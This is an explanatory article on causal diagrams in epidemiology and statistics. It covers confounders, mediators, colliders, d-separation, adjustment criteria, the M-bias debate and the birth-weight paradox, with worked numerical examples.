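# Causal diagrams (DAGs): how to use them to handle confounders, mediators and colliders

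## How to read a causal diagram

A causal diagram, also called a directed acyclic graph (DAG), shows which variables cause which. Each variable is a point, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to a variable you have already left. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use these diagrams to work out what a dataset can show about cause and effect.

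Researchers need causal diagrams because an association between two variables can arise in several ways. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) lists five: the first variable may affect the second, the second may affect the first, something else may cause both, both may influence which cases get into the sample, or the association may be chance. A bigger sample helps only with chance. For example, users of a British symptom-tracking app in 2020 who took ACE inhibitors, a common blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely to report a COVID-19 infection, even after researchers adjusted for age, weight, sex, diabetes and heart disease. Among users who had been tested, the drug looked mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the two groups of users had come into the data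 in different ways. Researchers can't learn this from the figures alone. They have to know something about how the figures arose, and a causal diagram is a way to write that knowledge down.

### Nodes, arrows and paths

Each variable is a node. An arrow from X to Y means that X may affect Y directly, without passing through any other variable in the diagram. Whether an effect is direct therefore depends on the diagram's level of detail, as Greenland and Pearl (2017) point out in *Causal Diagrams*. Adding an intermediate step turns one arrow into two. The variables with arrows into X are its parents, and the variables one can reach from X by following arrows forward are its descendants.

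A path is any chain of arrows linking two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Routes that run against the arrows count because an effect gives information about its cause, and associations in data reflect that information. For example, a wet pavement is evidence of rain even though it does not cause rain.

Most of a causal diagram's assumptions are in its missing arrows. *Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Imai, 2021) explains that an arrow represents a direct effect that may or may not be zero, while a missing arrow means the direct effect is assumed to be exactly zero. The diagram should also include every common cause of any two variables in it, so leaving a variable out assumes that it is not a common cause. The sociologist Felix Elwert, quoted in the blog post *Causal Diagrams* (2018), called present arrows expressions of ignorance and missing ones claims of knowledge. When in doubt,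 it is therefore more cautious to draw the arrow. If an arrow connects every pair of variables, the diagram places no restriction on the associations in the data.

Causal diagrams have no loops, so they need a way to show feedback, such as income and consumption affecting each other. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to draw a separate node for each variable in each period. Income this year then affects consumption next year, which affects next year's income, and so on.

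The American geneticist Sewall Wright published path diagrams of this kind in 1921. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, came to them through artificial intelligence research. In the 1980s, Pearl argued that machines should reason with probabilities. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research recalled in *Communications of the ACM* that people who held this view in 1985 were outside the field's mainstream. Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) used diagrams to describe probabilities compactly. In a 1995 paper and the book *Causality* (2000), Pearl turned them into a method for predicting the effects of interventions. By then, epidemiologists were adopting the method. Pearl won the 2011 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, introduced the subject to general readers.

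### Chain, fork and collider

The paths in any causal diagram consist of three patterns, and the important feature of each is how it behaves under conditioning. Conditioning on a variable means comparing cases within levels of it, by sorting them into groups, putting the variable in a regression or restricting the sample. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the patterns with examples from student life.

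In a chain, X → M → Y, the middle variable is a mediator. Finals season brings students onto campus, and students on campus buy bubble tea, so finals season is associated with higher bubble tea sales. Among days with equal numbers of students on campus, the association disappears.

In a fork, X ← M → Y, M is a confounder because it causes both X and Y. For example, a heavy courseload leads students to drink more coffee and also lowers their grades, so coffee drinking would be correlated with poor grades even if coffee had no effect on grades. In that case, the correlation would disappear among students with the same courseload, which is why analysts adjust for confounders.

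In a collider, X → M ← Y, conditioning on M creates an association between X and Y instead of removing one. For example, procrastination and test anxiety both lower exam grades and are otherwise unrelated. They become associated when we condition on grades, such as by looking only at students with low grades.

Most people find the collider the hardest of the three, so a numerical example helps. Griffith and colleagues use the example of a selective school that values both academic and sporting ability. Suppose it has 400 applicants and admits anyone with at least one talent.

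| Talents | Applicants | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Academic and sporting | 100 | 100 |
| Academic only | 100 | 100 |
| Sporting only | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 |

Among the applicants, 100 of the 200 academic ones and 100 of the 200 others are sporty, so the two talents are unrelated. The school admits 300 of these applicants. All 200 academic applicants get in, and half of them are sporty. The other 100 pupils are all sporty, because non-academic applicants could get in only through sport. A teacher who studied only the school's pupils would conclude that academic ability is bad for sport.

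The size and even the direction of this distortion depend on how the two causes combine. Suppose the school admitted 80% of applicants with both talents, 40% of those with one and 20% of those with neither. Then two-thirds of the academic pupils would be sporty, and so would two-thirds of the other pupils. The talents are not associated among admitted pupils because each talent doubles the chance of admission, whether or not the applicant has the other. They are still associated among rejected applicants, where 25% of the academic ones are sporty, compared with 43% of the rest. Conditioning on a collider is therefore a reason to expect an association, but the diagram alone does not give its size or sign.

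Ambuehl and colleagues review experiments on whether people can reason correctly about causes without learning these rules, and the results are mixed. In one, about two-thirds of subjects consistently recognised that holding a mediator fixed blocks the influence of the earlier cause. In a 2014 experiment by the psychologist Bob Rehder, subjects who knew the mediator's value still judged the effect more likely when the earlier cause was present. They may have been considering causes they weren't told about. For example, someone told that jogging causes both fitness and weight loss may reasonably assume that cycling does too, in which case fitness and weight loss would be associated even among people who jog the same amount. If the subjects were thinking this way, they were reasoning correctly about a different diagram, which is a good reason to draw the diagram before arguing about it.

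### d-separation

Real diagrams have many paths between the same two variables, and Pearl's d-separation rule (the "d" stands for "directional") covers them all. Let S be the set of variables an analyst conditions on, possibly none. A path is closed, given S, if at least one of these holds:

- somewhere along it is a non-collider, meaning the middle of a chain or a fork, that belongs to S;
- somewhere along it is a collider, and neither that collider nor any of its descendants belongs to S.

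A path is closed if at least one point on it is closed, and open otherwise. If every path between two variables is closed, S d-separates them, and they are independent within levels of S in every probability distribution compatible with the diagram. If any path is open, they are dependent in at least one such distribution.

Greenland and Pearl use a diagram with six variables and eight arrows: A → C, B → C, A → E, C → E, C → F, B → D, C → D and E → D. In this example, A is air pollution, B is sex, C is airway reactivity, D is asthma, E is antihistamine treatment and F is the result of a breathing test. Whether treatment (E) and sex (B) are independent depends on the six paths that link them.

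| Path from E to B | Conditioning on nothing | On C | On A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| E ← C ← B | open | closed at C | closed at C |
| E ← A → C ← B | closed at C | open | closed at A |
| E → D ← B | closed at D | closed at D | closed at D |
| E → D ← C ← B | closed at D | closed at C and D | closed at C and D |
| E ← C → D ← B | closed at D | closed at C and D | closed at C and D |
| E ← A → C → D ← B | closed at D | closed at C and D | closed at A, C and D |

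With no conditioning, the chain between treatment (E) and sex (B) through airway reactivity (C) is open, so treatment and sex are associated. Conditioning on C closes that chain but opens the path through pollution (A), because C is a collider on that path. Among people with equally reactive airways, those in clean air must have another cause for their reactivity, which could be sex, so pollution is associated with sex, and pollution also affects treatment. Conditioning on A as well closes this path, so A and C together d-separate E from B.

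Conditioning on a descendant of a collider can also open a path, which is easy to forget. Pollution (A) and sex (B) are independent in this diagram because every path between them contains a collider. A study might include only people with a bad breathing test (F). The test isn't on any path between pollution and sex, but its result is evidence about C, so selecting on it imperfectly selects on C and opens the path A → C ← B. In the school example, surveying people who wear the school's uniform would be as misleading as surveying the pupils on its register. Readers can practice by clicking through small diagrams in DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears*, a web page adapted from Pearl's *Causality*.

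Pearl uses probability to justify why d-separation has exactly these conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that unsatisfying, since one can describe causes in a system that involves no chance. They defined a separate condition, about how values propagate from variable to variable, and proved that it is equivalent to d-separation. A computer has checked the proof. The rule therefore depends only on the diagram's structure, whatever probabilities one later attaches to it.

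### Seeing and doing

P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y that an analyst observes among cases where X happened to be x. P(Y | do(X = x)), in Pearl's notation, is the distribution Y would have if someone set X to x. Shalizi (2015), in *Graphical Causal Models*, describes the first as selecting a sub-population and the second as producing a new one. Greenland and Pearl warn that the word "control" blurs this distinction, because an experimenter who controls a variable sets its value, while an analyst who controls for it only conditions on it.

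On the diagram, an intervention on X deletes every arrow into X and leaves the rest alone. Shalizi's example is whether brushing one's teeth prevents heart disease. It might, by way of gum disease and inflammation. But health-conscious people brush more, and they also exercise more and eat better. Write Z for health consciousness, X for brushing and Y for heart disease. The diagram lets one break the joint distribution into one factor per variable, each depending only on that variable's parents (leaving out exercise, diet and the other intermediate steps):

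P(Z, X, Y) = P(Z) · P(X | Z) · P(Y | X, Z)

If a researcher makes everyone brush, health consciousness no longer has any say in who does. The arrow Z → X goes, and its factor goes with it:

P(Z, Y | do(X = x)) = P(Z) · P(Y | X = x, Z)

An invented example shows how much an association can differ from a causal effect. Suppose half the population is health-conscious. Of these people, 80% brush their teeth regularly and 10% get heart disease; of the others, 20% brush regularly and 30% get heart disease. Suppose also that brushing has no effect on heart disease. Then 14% of brushers get heart disease (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%), compared with 26% of non-brushers. The rate would be 20% whether everybody was made to brush or forbidden to, so the 12-point gap is due entirely to health consciousness.

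A randomised trial removes the arrow from a confounder to the treatment in reality, and a policy occasionally does the same by accident. Ambuehl and colleagues cite the American draft lottery, which broke the usual link between a man's social background and his military service.

Deleting arrows from a causal diagram gives the right answer only if the remaining mechanisms stay the same. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, note that they sometimes don't. For example, giving patients a treatment may change how they behave or report their symptoms in ways the diagram omits. That the mechanisms stay the same is an assumption about the world, and it can't be checked from the diagram alone.

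### What data can test

Data can sometimes show that a diagram is wrong, because each d-separation implies an independence that we can look for in the data. The six-variable diagram implies that pollution and sex are independent, that treatment and sex are independent given pollution and airway reactivity, and that the breathing test is independent of every other variable given airway reactivity. If women get more antihistamines than men with the same airway reactivity and pollution exposure, the diagram is missing something, perhaps an arrow from sex to treatment.

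Passing such tests does not prove a diagram right, because different diagrams can make the same predictions. The chain X → M → Y and the fork X ← M → Y both imply only that X and Y are independent given M. Testing for independencies therefore cannot tell them apart, however much observational data we have, even though changing X would affect M and Y in the chain and neither in the fork. Thomas Verma and Pearl showed in 1990 that two diagrams imply the same independencies if and only if they have arrows between the same pairs of variables and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents have no arrow between them.

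Colliders therefore make it possible to orient arrows from data, but how much they help varies widely between diagrams. Three variables that are all joined to one another give six possible diagrams, none of which has a testable implication. In the six-variable diagram above, by contrast, reversing any arrow or combination of arrows would create or destroy a collider of the relevant kind or produce a loop, so by the Verma–Pearl criterion an algorithm could in principle recover the whole diagram from a list of independencies.

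That would also require assuming faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independencies except those that d-separation implies. d-separation guarantees independence, but independence can also arise by coincidence. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a simple case, in which X affects Z both directly and through Y. If a unit of X raises Y by 2 and each unit of Y raises Z by 3, the route through Y adds 6 to Z. If the direct effect subtracts 6, the two effects cancel and X and Z are independent. An algorithm that assumed faithfulness would then wrongly leave X and Z unconnected.

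At least in that case, changing X would not change Z on average. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying case, in which a hidden common cause cancels a real effect. If the common cause affects the first variable with strength a and the second with strength b, and the first affects the second with strength c, the covariance between the two variables is ab + c, which is zero when c = −ab. This could happen if doctors gave a drug to the sickest patients and it helped just enough to bring them level with everyone else. The data would show no association, so someone who assumed faithfulness would wrongly conclude that the drug has no effect.

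Defenders of faithfulness are right that exact cancellation is infinitely unlikely, because the values with c exactly equal to −ab fill no volume among all possible values of a, b and c. This doesn't help much in practice, because nobody can distinguish an exact cancellation from a near one with a finite sample, and near ones are not rare. Wang and colleagues cite a 2013 result that they can occupy a substantial part of the space of possibilities. Soares and colleagues instead assume that a weak association limits how strong the hidden effect can be, and estimate that limit from randomised trials on similar problems. This seems to reflect the uncertainty better, though it requires the trials.

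Greenland and Pearl also doubt that faithfulness is safe to assume routinely, and they point to real cases in which confounding nearly cancels an effect and so hides it. But the assumption is needed only to infer arrows from independencies. Someone who draws the arrows from prior knowledge and then checks which paths are open doesn't need it.

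## Choosing which variables to adjust for

To estimate an exposure's effect on an outcome, an analyst has to deal with backdoor paths, which are paths between the two that begin with an arrow into the exposure. None of the association that these paths carry is an effect of the exposure. The aim of adjustment is to close them and leave the causal paths alone. With a diagram in hand, an analyst can do this in five steps:

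1. Name the effect: which exposure, which outcome, in which population, and whether the total effect or only part of it.
2. List every path between the exposure and the outcome.
3. Find measured variables that close every backdoor path.
4. Keep the causal paths open, by leaving out mediators and other effects of the exposure.
5. Check whether conditioning on the chosen variables opens a path at a collider. If it does, add a variable that closes that path, or choose a different set.

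People often forget to check whether adjusting for a variable opens a new path. The six-variable asthma diagram includes pollution (A), sex (B), airway reactivity (C), asthma (D) and antihistamine treatment (E). It has four backdoor paths from E to D: E ← C → D, E ← A → C → D, E ← C ← B → D and E ← A → C ← B → D. In *Causal Diagrams for Epidemiologic Research*, Greenland, Pearl and Robins (1999) showed colleagues and students a version of this diagram and asked for the smallest set of variables that would remove the bias in the estimated effect of E on D. By far the most common answer was C alone. Adjusting for C closes the first three paths but opens the fourth, where C is a collider, so the analyst must also adjust for A or B.

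### The backdoor criterion

Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the exact condition. A set of variables Z satisfies the backdoor criterion for the effect of X on Y if:

- no variable in Z is a descendant of X; and
- Z closes every backdoor path from X to Y.

If Z satisfies the criterion, this adjustment formula gives the effect of setting X to x:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

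The formula takes the frequency of the outcome among people with exposure x at each level of Z, then averages these frequencies, weighting each by that level's share of the whole population. A crude comparison averages the same frequencies but weights them by P(z | x), each level's share of the people with exposure x. The formula also requires some people with each exposure at every level of Z, because otherwise some of the frequencies can't be calculated.

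If several sets satisfy the criterion, the analyst can pick the one that is cheapest to measure or gives the most precise estimate. The direct causes of X always satisfy it, so an analyst who has measured all of them can ignore the rest of the diagram.

### A confounder and a mediator

Suppose 500 patients have a mild form of a disease and 500 have a severe form, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

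| | Given the drug | Recovered | Not given it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

Recovery is 10 percentage points higher with the drug in both mild and severe cases, but the drug looks harmful overall because 58% of patients recover with it and 72% without it. Severity is a confounder, and the only backdoor path is drug ← severity → recovery, so adjusting for severity is enough. Half of all patients have severe cases, so the adjustment formula gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% with the drug and 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% without it, an increase of 10 percentage points.

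*Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) describes a reversal like this in real data, from a 1986 comparison of two ways to remove kidney stones. Open surgery cleared 78.0% of cases and a newer, less invasive procedure cleared 82.6%. But surgery did better for both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). The newer procedure did better overall because doctors tended to use it for the easier cases. Weighting by stone size gives about 83% for surgery and 78% for the newer procedure.

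The comparison within groups is not always the right one. Suppose a randomised trial tests another drug, which works by reducing fever. It cuts the share of patients with fever from 50% to 25%, and 80% of patients without fever recover, compared with 40% of those with it. Then 70% recover with the drug (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%) and 60% without it, a total effect of 10 points. If the analyst adjusts for fever, the estimated effect falls to zero, because patients with the same fever status recover at the same rate in both arms. The adjusted estimate measures only the drug's effect by routes other than fever.

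Even that answer may be wrong if something else affects both fever and recovery. Suppose frail patients are more likely to have a fever and less likely to recover. Fever is then a collider on the path drug → fever ← frailty → recovery. Patients who have a fever despite taking the drug will tend to be frailer than those who have one without it, so the drug will look worse than it is. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because the analyst introduces the bias afterwards by adjusting for fever.

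Adjusting for an effect of the exposure can cause bias even if that effect is not a mediator. Greenland and colleagues describe studies of oestrogen and cancer of the womb lining in which researchers stratified on uterine bleeding to try to correct for the fact that bleeding leads doctors to look for cancer. Both oestrogen and cancer can cause bleeding, so bleeding was a collider. Stratifying on it drastically reduced the association between oestrogen and cancer, and Greenland and colleagues think this probably created a bias instead of removing one.

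### Adjusting for everything measured before treatment

Many analysts follow a simpler rule, which is to adjust for everything measured before treatment. It needs no diagram, and it avoids the mistakes with fever and bleeding because nothing that precedes a treatment can be an effect of it. But a variable can precede treatment and still be a collider. The standard example is an M-shaped diagram:

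X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y

Suppose X and Y are connected only by the path X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y, where U₁ and U₂ are unmeasured. The path is closed at Z, so the crude comparison of X and Y is unbiased. Conditioning on Z opens the path and creates what statisticians call M-bias. The analyst can't close the path again without measuring U₁ or U₂.

Shrier and Platt (2008), in *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs*, consider whether warming up prevents sports injuries. In their diagram, adjusting for muscle fatigue and tissue weakness is enough to remove confounding. Adding previous injury creates bias, because it is a common effect of team motivation, which also affects warming up, and of playing a contact sport, which also affects the risk of injury. Yet previous injury would pass the usual statistical checks for a confounder, because it is associated with warming up, predicts injury, and changes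 the estimate when added.

Ian Shrier had raised the problem earlier in 2008, in a letter to *Statistics in Medicine* about Donald Rubin's work. Rubin favoured propensity scores, which summarise many covariates as each person's estimated probability of receiving the treatment. Shrier asked whether using them could increase bias. Pearl (2008), in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*, answered that it could, because with enough data propensity scores give the same result as stratifying on the same covariates, including any M-bias.

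Rubin defended adjusting for a wide range of pre-treatment variables. In *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis* (2008), Rubin argued that researchers should design observational studies to approximate randomised experiments, and should do so without looking at the outcomes. Randomisation tends to balance every pre-treatment characteristic between the groups, so it is natural to try to balance every one that has been measured. Rubin also argued that Bayesian statistics requires conditioning on everything observed, and that leaving some covariates out was "nonscientific ad hockery". Rubin thought M-bias would be rare because it needed such a delicate arrangement of causes.

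Pearl (2009), in *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, replied that M-bias follows from the arrows whatever their strengths, so it does not require finely tuned numbers. Similar structures occur inside larger diagrams whenever a covariate only reflects several hidden factors, even though pure M-shaped diagrams may be rare. Pearl's example was seat-belt use, a covariate listed in Rubin's account of the American tobacco litigation. Wearing a seat belt affects neither smoking nor lung disease, but it reflects a person's attitudes to social norms and to health, some of which may affect smoking and others lung disease. Among people who wear seat belts, those who care little about norms are more likely to care about their health, so adjusting for seat-belt use creates an association between the two attitudes.

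Pearl also rejected the appeal to Bayesian statistics. Bayesians are supposed to use what they know, including what they know about causes, and almost everyone already agrees not to adjust for mediators when estimating a total effect. *Rubinism* (2009), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, agreed with Pearl that nothing in Rubin's theory of causal effects requires conditioning on all the information.

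Pearl seems clearly right that the rule can fail. How much this matters depends on the size of the bias, which Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, worked out for linear models in which the treatment has no effect. If the four arrows of the M have strengths a, b, c and d, measured as correlations, adjusting for Z produces a bias of

−abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

M-bias is close to the product of four correlations, so it is usually tiny and becomes large only when the correlations are large. Its size is 0.0016 if all four are 0.2, and 0.0082 if they are all 0.3. By comparison, failing to adjust for an ordinary confounder whose two arrows each have a strength of 0.2 gives a bias of 0.04.

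Ding and Miratrix then added arrows from Z to both treatment and outcome, which makes Z a confounder as well as a collider. When every arrow has strength 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and 0.0017 with it. Adjusting gave the smaller bias in 71–75% of the combinations of strengths they considered. They also doubted the seat-belt example, since income and family background probably affect both kinds of attitude, and attitudes to health probably affect smoking directly. If either is true, adjusting for seat belts tends to remove more bias than it adds. They concluded that adjusting for all pretreatment covariates is reasonable in linear systems, except in extreme cases.

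Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted Ding and Miratrix's algebra but not their conclusion. Pearl put M-bias at 21–33% of the confounding that would exist if the two hidden causes were correlated, when the correlations are 0.2 to 0.3, and at 94–137% when they are 0.6 to 0.7. These percentages are too high. Ding and Miratrix's formula gives about 20–30% and 69–92%, so M-bias is still not negligible by comparison. Pearl's better objection was that Ding and Miratrix had concentrated on positive correlations. With some mixtures of positive and negative correlations, the two biases reinforce each other instead of partly cancelling.

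*M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes* (Thoemmes, 2015) tested this by computing the bias for millions of combinations of strengths, positive and negative.

| Diagram | Adjusting gives the smaller bias | Better by at least 0.05 | Worse by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, with correlated hidden causes | 56% | 6% | 13% |
| Butterfly | 85% | 62.5% | 5% |
| Butterfly, with correlated hidden causes | 69% | 50% | 9% |

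Pearl was right about the M with correlated causes, where adjusting is roughly as likely to increase bias as to reduce it and usually makes little difference. Ding and Miratrix were right about the butterfly. In the last and most general diagram, adjusting usually helps, but when it does noticeable harm, the bias grows by 2.42 on average. However, a standardised coefficient can be that large only if the treatment and the covariate have a correlation above 0.9, which an analyst would notice. All these percentages are shares of a grid of numbers, and nobody knows how often real studies fall in each part of the grid.

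Imai's lecture slides include a sensible compromise by Tyler VanderWeele and Ilya Shpitser, which is to adjust for every measured pretreatment variable that causes the treatment, the outcome or both. This rule includes severity and excludes seat belts. It is guaranteed to work only if some set of the measured variables satisfies the backdoor criterion, but it requires much less knowledge than drawing a full diagram. Drawing the diagram also may not change which variables researchers adjust for. Thoemmes recalls spending many hours on one with colleagues who were studying whether chronic pain causes depression. In the end they adjusted for every pretreatment variable they had.

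### Choosing a sample is also conditioning

Analysts can condition on a collider without adjusting for anything. Studying only certain people has the same effect as stratifying on whatever got them into the study, as in the selective school example. Griffith and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 testing in Britain in early 2020. Suppose only health workers and people ill enough for hospital could get a test. The health workers in the data would include many mild cases, while everyone else would be seriously ill. Working in health care would then appear to protect against severe disease, when it might increase the risk in the whole population.

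Registers that cover a whole country let researchers see how selection affects an estimate. Zhang, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of potential collider bias*, followed 3.7 million Danes aged 30 or over from March 2020 to April 2021. They estimated the hazard ratio for death from COVID-19, the factor by which the death rate rises with each extra 0.55 µg/m³ of fine particles in the air. They repeated the analysis first with only people who had tested positive, then with only those in hospital.

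| People studied | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 1.23 | 1.04–1.44 |
| Infected | 1.08 | 0.93–1.26 |
| Hospitalised | 1.04 | 0.87–1.24 |

The team blamed collider bias. Pollution makes infection and hospital admission more likely, and so do other risk factors for death, such as heart disease. Patients who breathed clean air are therefore more likely than other patients to have one of these other risk factors, which makes pollution look less dangerous.

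This may well be part of the explanation, but infection is also a mediator. The study counted a death as a COVID-19 death only if it came within 30 days of a positive test, so only infected people could be counted as COVID-19 deaths. The hazard ratio for the general population therefore includes any effect of pollution on catching the virus, while the one for infected people leaves it out. If pollution raised the infection rate by 14% and the death rate among the infected by 8%, the hazard ratio would be about 1.23 in the population and 1.08 among the infected, even without collider bias. Some of the fall is therefore expected, but we can't tell how much from the three hazard ratios.

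Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for collider bias by using a national health survey to estimate each person's chance of entering the patient group, then giving more weight to patients who had been unlikely to enter it. This raised the hazard ratio for fine particles among the infected from 1.08 to 1.19, close to the population's 1.23. But weights that make patients resemble the general population can also restore the effect of pollution on infection, so the improvement doesn't show that collider bias had lowered the hazard ratio. For nitrogen dioxide, the correction overshot, raising the hazard ratio among the infected from 1.04 to 1.39, which was 1.19 times the population figure (95% interval 1.05 to 1.38). The team suspects that the survey caused this, because both nitrogen dioxide levels and willingness to answer surveys differ between town and country.

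### When no measured set is enough

Often the confounder that matters is one that nobody measured. A mediator can sometimes rescue the analysis, through what Pearl calls the front-door criterion. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl's example is a hidden gene that causes both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. Smoking deposits tar in the lungs, and tar causes cancer. An analyst who can't measure the gene can still estimate the effect of smoking in two steps. The effect of smoking on tar needs no adjustment, because the gene does not affect tar except through smoking. The effect of tar on cancer does need adjustment, but smoking closes its only backdoor path, tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer. Writing X for smoking, Z for tar and Y for cancer, the combined formula is

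P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

where x′ runs over all levels of smoking. If smoking raised the share of people with tar deposits by 60 points, and tar raised the risk of cancer by 10 points, smoking would raise the risk by 6 points.

The method works only if the mediator lies on every causal path from the exposure to the outcome, no backdoor path from the exposure to the mediator is open, and adjusting for the exposure closes every backdoor path from the mediator to the outcome. These conditions are hard to meet. If smoking also damaged the lungs other than through tar, the formula would miss that part of the effect. Pearl acknowledges that researchers usually can't test such assumptions with observational data.

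A more widely applicable option is sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the doctors in the first drug example had not recorded severity. The analyst would see only that recovery was 14 points lower with the drug. The bias from a hidden factor equals its effect on recovery times the difference in how common it is between the two groups. If the factor lowered recovery by 40 points, it would have to be more than 35 points more common among treated patients for the drug to be beneficial. Doctors could judge whether that was plausible. In the example, severe illness was 60 points more common among treated patients, which gives a bias of 24 points, so the drug's effect changes from −14 to +10 points after correction.

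The same approach works for selection. Researchers found that app users on ACE inhibitors reported COVID-19 more often, then tried different assumptions about how the drug and the symptoms might affect who used the app. According to Griffith and colleagues, the researchers found that non-random participation was enough to explain the whole association.

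## Drawing a diagram, and how well researchers do it

Choosing an adjustment set is mostly mechanical once there is a diagram, but someone has to draw the diagram first. Feeney, Hartwig and Davies (2025), in *How to use directed acyclic graphs*, a guide for clinical researchers, divide the work into seven steps:

1. Fix the question: the population, the exposure, the outcome and the effect to estimate.
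2. List everything that causes the exposure, the outcome or selection into the study, whether or not anyone can measure it. Add any common cause of two variables already on the list, then draw the arrows.
3. Show the draft to more experts and revise it until they agree. If they can't agree, keep the rival diagrams and use them to plan sensitivity analyses. Preregister the diagram, which means putting it on record before analysing the data.
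4. Use the diagram to decide which data to collect, or which existing dataset to use.
5. Choose the analysis and the adjustment set from the diagram, and explain any departure from it.
6. Plan sensitivity analyses for variables that are missing or badly measured.
7. Publish the diagram with the results.

Ideally, researchers draw the diagram before they have the data. A diagram limited to the variables in a dataset cannot show that an important one is missing, and a researcher who draws it after seeing the results can pick the version that supports those findings. Feeney and colleagues also warn against drawing arrows from each covariate to the exposure and the outcome but none between the covariates. Every covariate then looks like a simple confounder, so previous injury in the warm-up example would not appear as a collider.

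Their worked example asks whether alcohol use disorder raises the risk of dying within five years. The first draft has four other causes: family history of alcohol use, socioeconomic position, access to care and heavy drinking. In the second round, the team adds smoking, peers' drinking and an arrow from socioeconomic position directly to death. Leaving out that arrow would mean assuming that socioeconomic position affects death only through the variables already drawn. Finally, they add U, an unmeasured common cause such as family support.

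Without U, two adjustment sets are sufficient. Both contain access to care and heavy drinking. One adds socioeconomic position and the other adds family history, since adjusting for either closes the path disorder ← family history → socioeconomic position → death. If U is real, no set of measured variables is sufficient, and the team must either measure family support or do a sensitivity analysis.

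The example also shows how easily the first step can go wrong. Feeney and colleagues introduce the diagnosis as a measurable stand-in for heavy drinking, but both adjustment sets include heavy drinking. The analysis would therefore compare people who drink equally heavily, with and without the diagnosis. That comparison is reasonable, but it wouldn't estimate the effect of heavy drinking, because it leaves out the harm done by the drinking itself.

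Researchers get little help with the second step, where most of the assumptions enter. In *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, Poppe, Steen and colleagues (2024) screened 902 database records and followed up their reference lists, but found only 11 guides to drawing a diagram. Only one guide explained how to search the literature for this purpose.

### The birth-weight paradox

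Epidemiologists took up causal diagrams earlier than most other researchers. The 1999 paper by Greenland, Pearl and Robins introduced many of them to the rules, which they soon used to propose an answer to a puzzle from the 1960s. Smokers' babies weigh less on average than other babies and are more likely to die in infancy. But among babies of low birth weight, smokers' babies are *less* likely to die. Krieger and Davey Smith (2016), in *The tale wagged by the DAG*, recall that this pattern first drew attention during disputes, fuelled by tobacco company money, over whether smoking was harmful at all.

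In 2006, Sonia Hernández-Díaz and colleagues analysed American births from 1991. Infant mortality was 55% higher among smokers' babies overall, but 21% lower among those who weighed under 2,500 grams. They explained the reversal with a collider. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so do other problems, such as birth defects, that are far more dangerous:

smoking → birth weight ← birth defect → death

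Low-weight babies whose mothers didn't smoke must be small for some other reason, which is more often serious. This can hide a large harm. In an invented example, 2% of all babies have a defect that always makes them small, and smoking makes many healthy babies small too. Smoking also raises every baby's risk of death by half, from 20% to 30% with the defect and from 1% to 1.5% without it.

| | Non-smokers' babies | Deaths | Smokers' babies | Deaths |
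|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low weight, defect | 200 | 40 | 200 | 60 |
| Low weight, no defect | 300 | 3 | 800 | 12 |
| All low weight | 500 | 43 (8.6%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |
| Normal weight | 9,500 | 95 (1.0%) | 9,000 | 135 (1.5%) |
| All | 10,000 | 138 (1.4%) | 10,000 | 207 (2.1%) |

Smoking harms every group of babies in this table, but the low-weight row makes it look protective.

Krieger and Davey Smith object that finding a possible collider bias in a diagram doesn't show that the bias exists or is large enough to explain the data. They prefer a biological account, in which random genetic or developmental accidents reduce birth weight and do much more damage than smoking. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, reply that such accidents are an example of the hidden cause in the diagram, and that researchers later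 checked whether hidden causes of plausible strength could explain the data. Daniel and colleagues seem right that the two explanations are nearly the same, though the biological one is more informative because it gives researchers something to look for.

Similar reversals still occur. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* (2025) describes one for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Preeclampsia raises the risk that the baby will die, but when analysts separate out the part of this effect that acts through preterm birth, the remaining direct effect looks protective.

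### What audits have found

Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, reviewed 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 that used causal diagrams. Most (73%) dated from 2015 or later. Only 62% of the 234 made a diagram available. About half stated which adjustment set the diagram implied, and 43% reported results using that set. None reported testing the diagram against the data.

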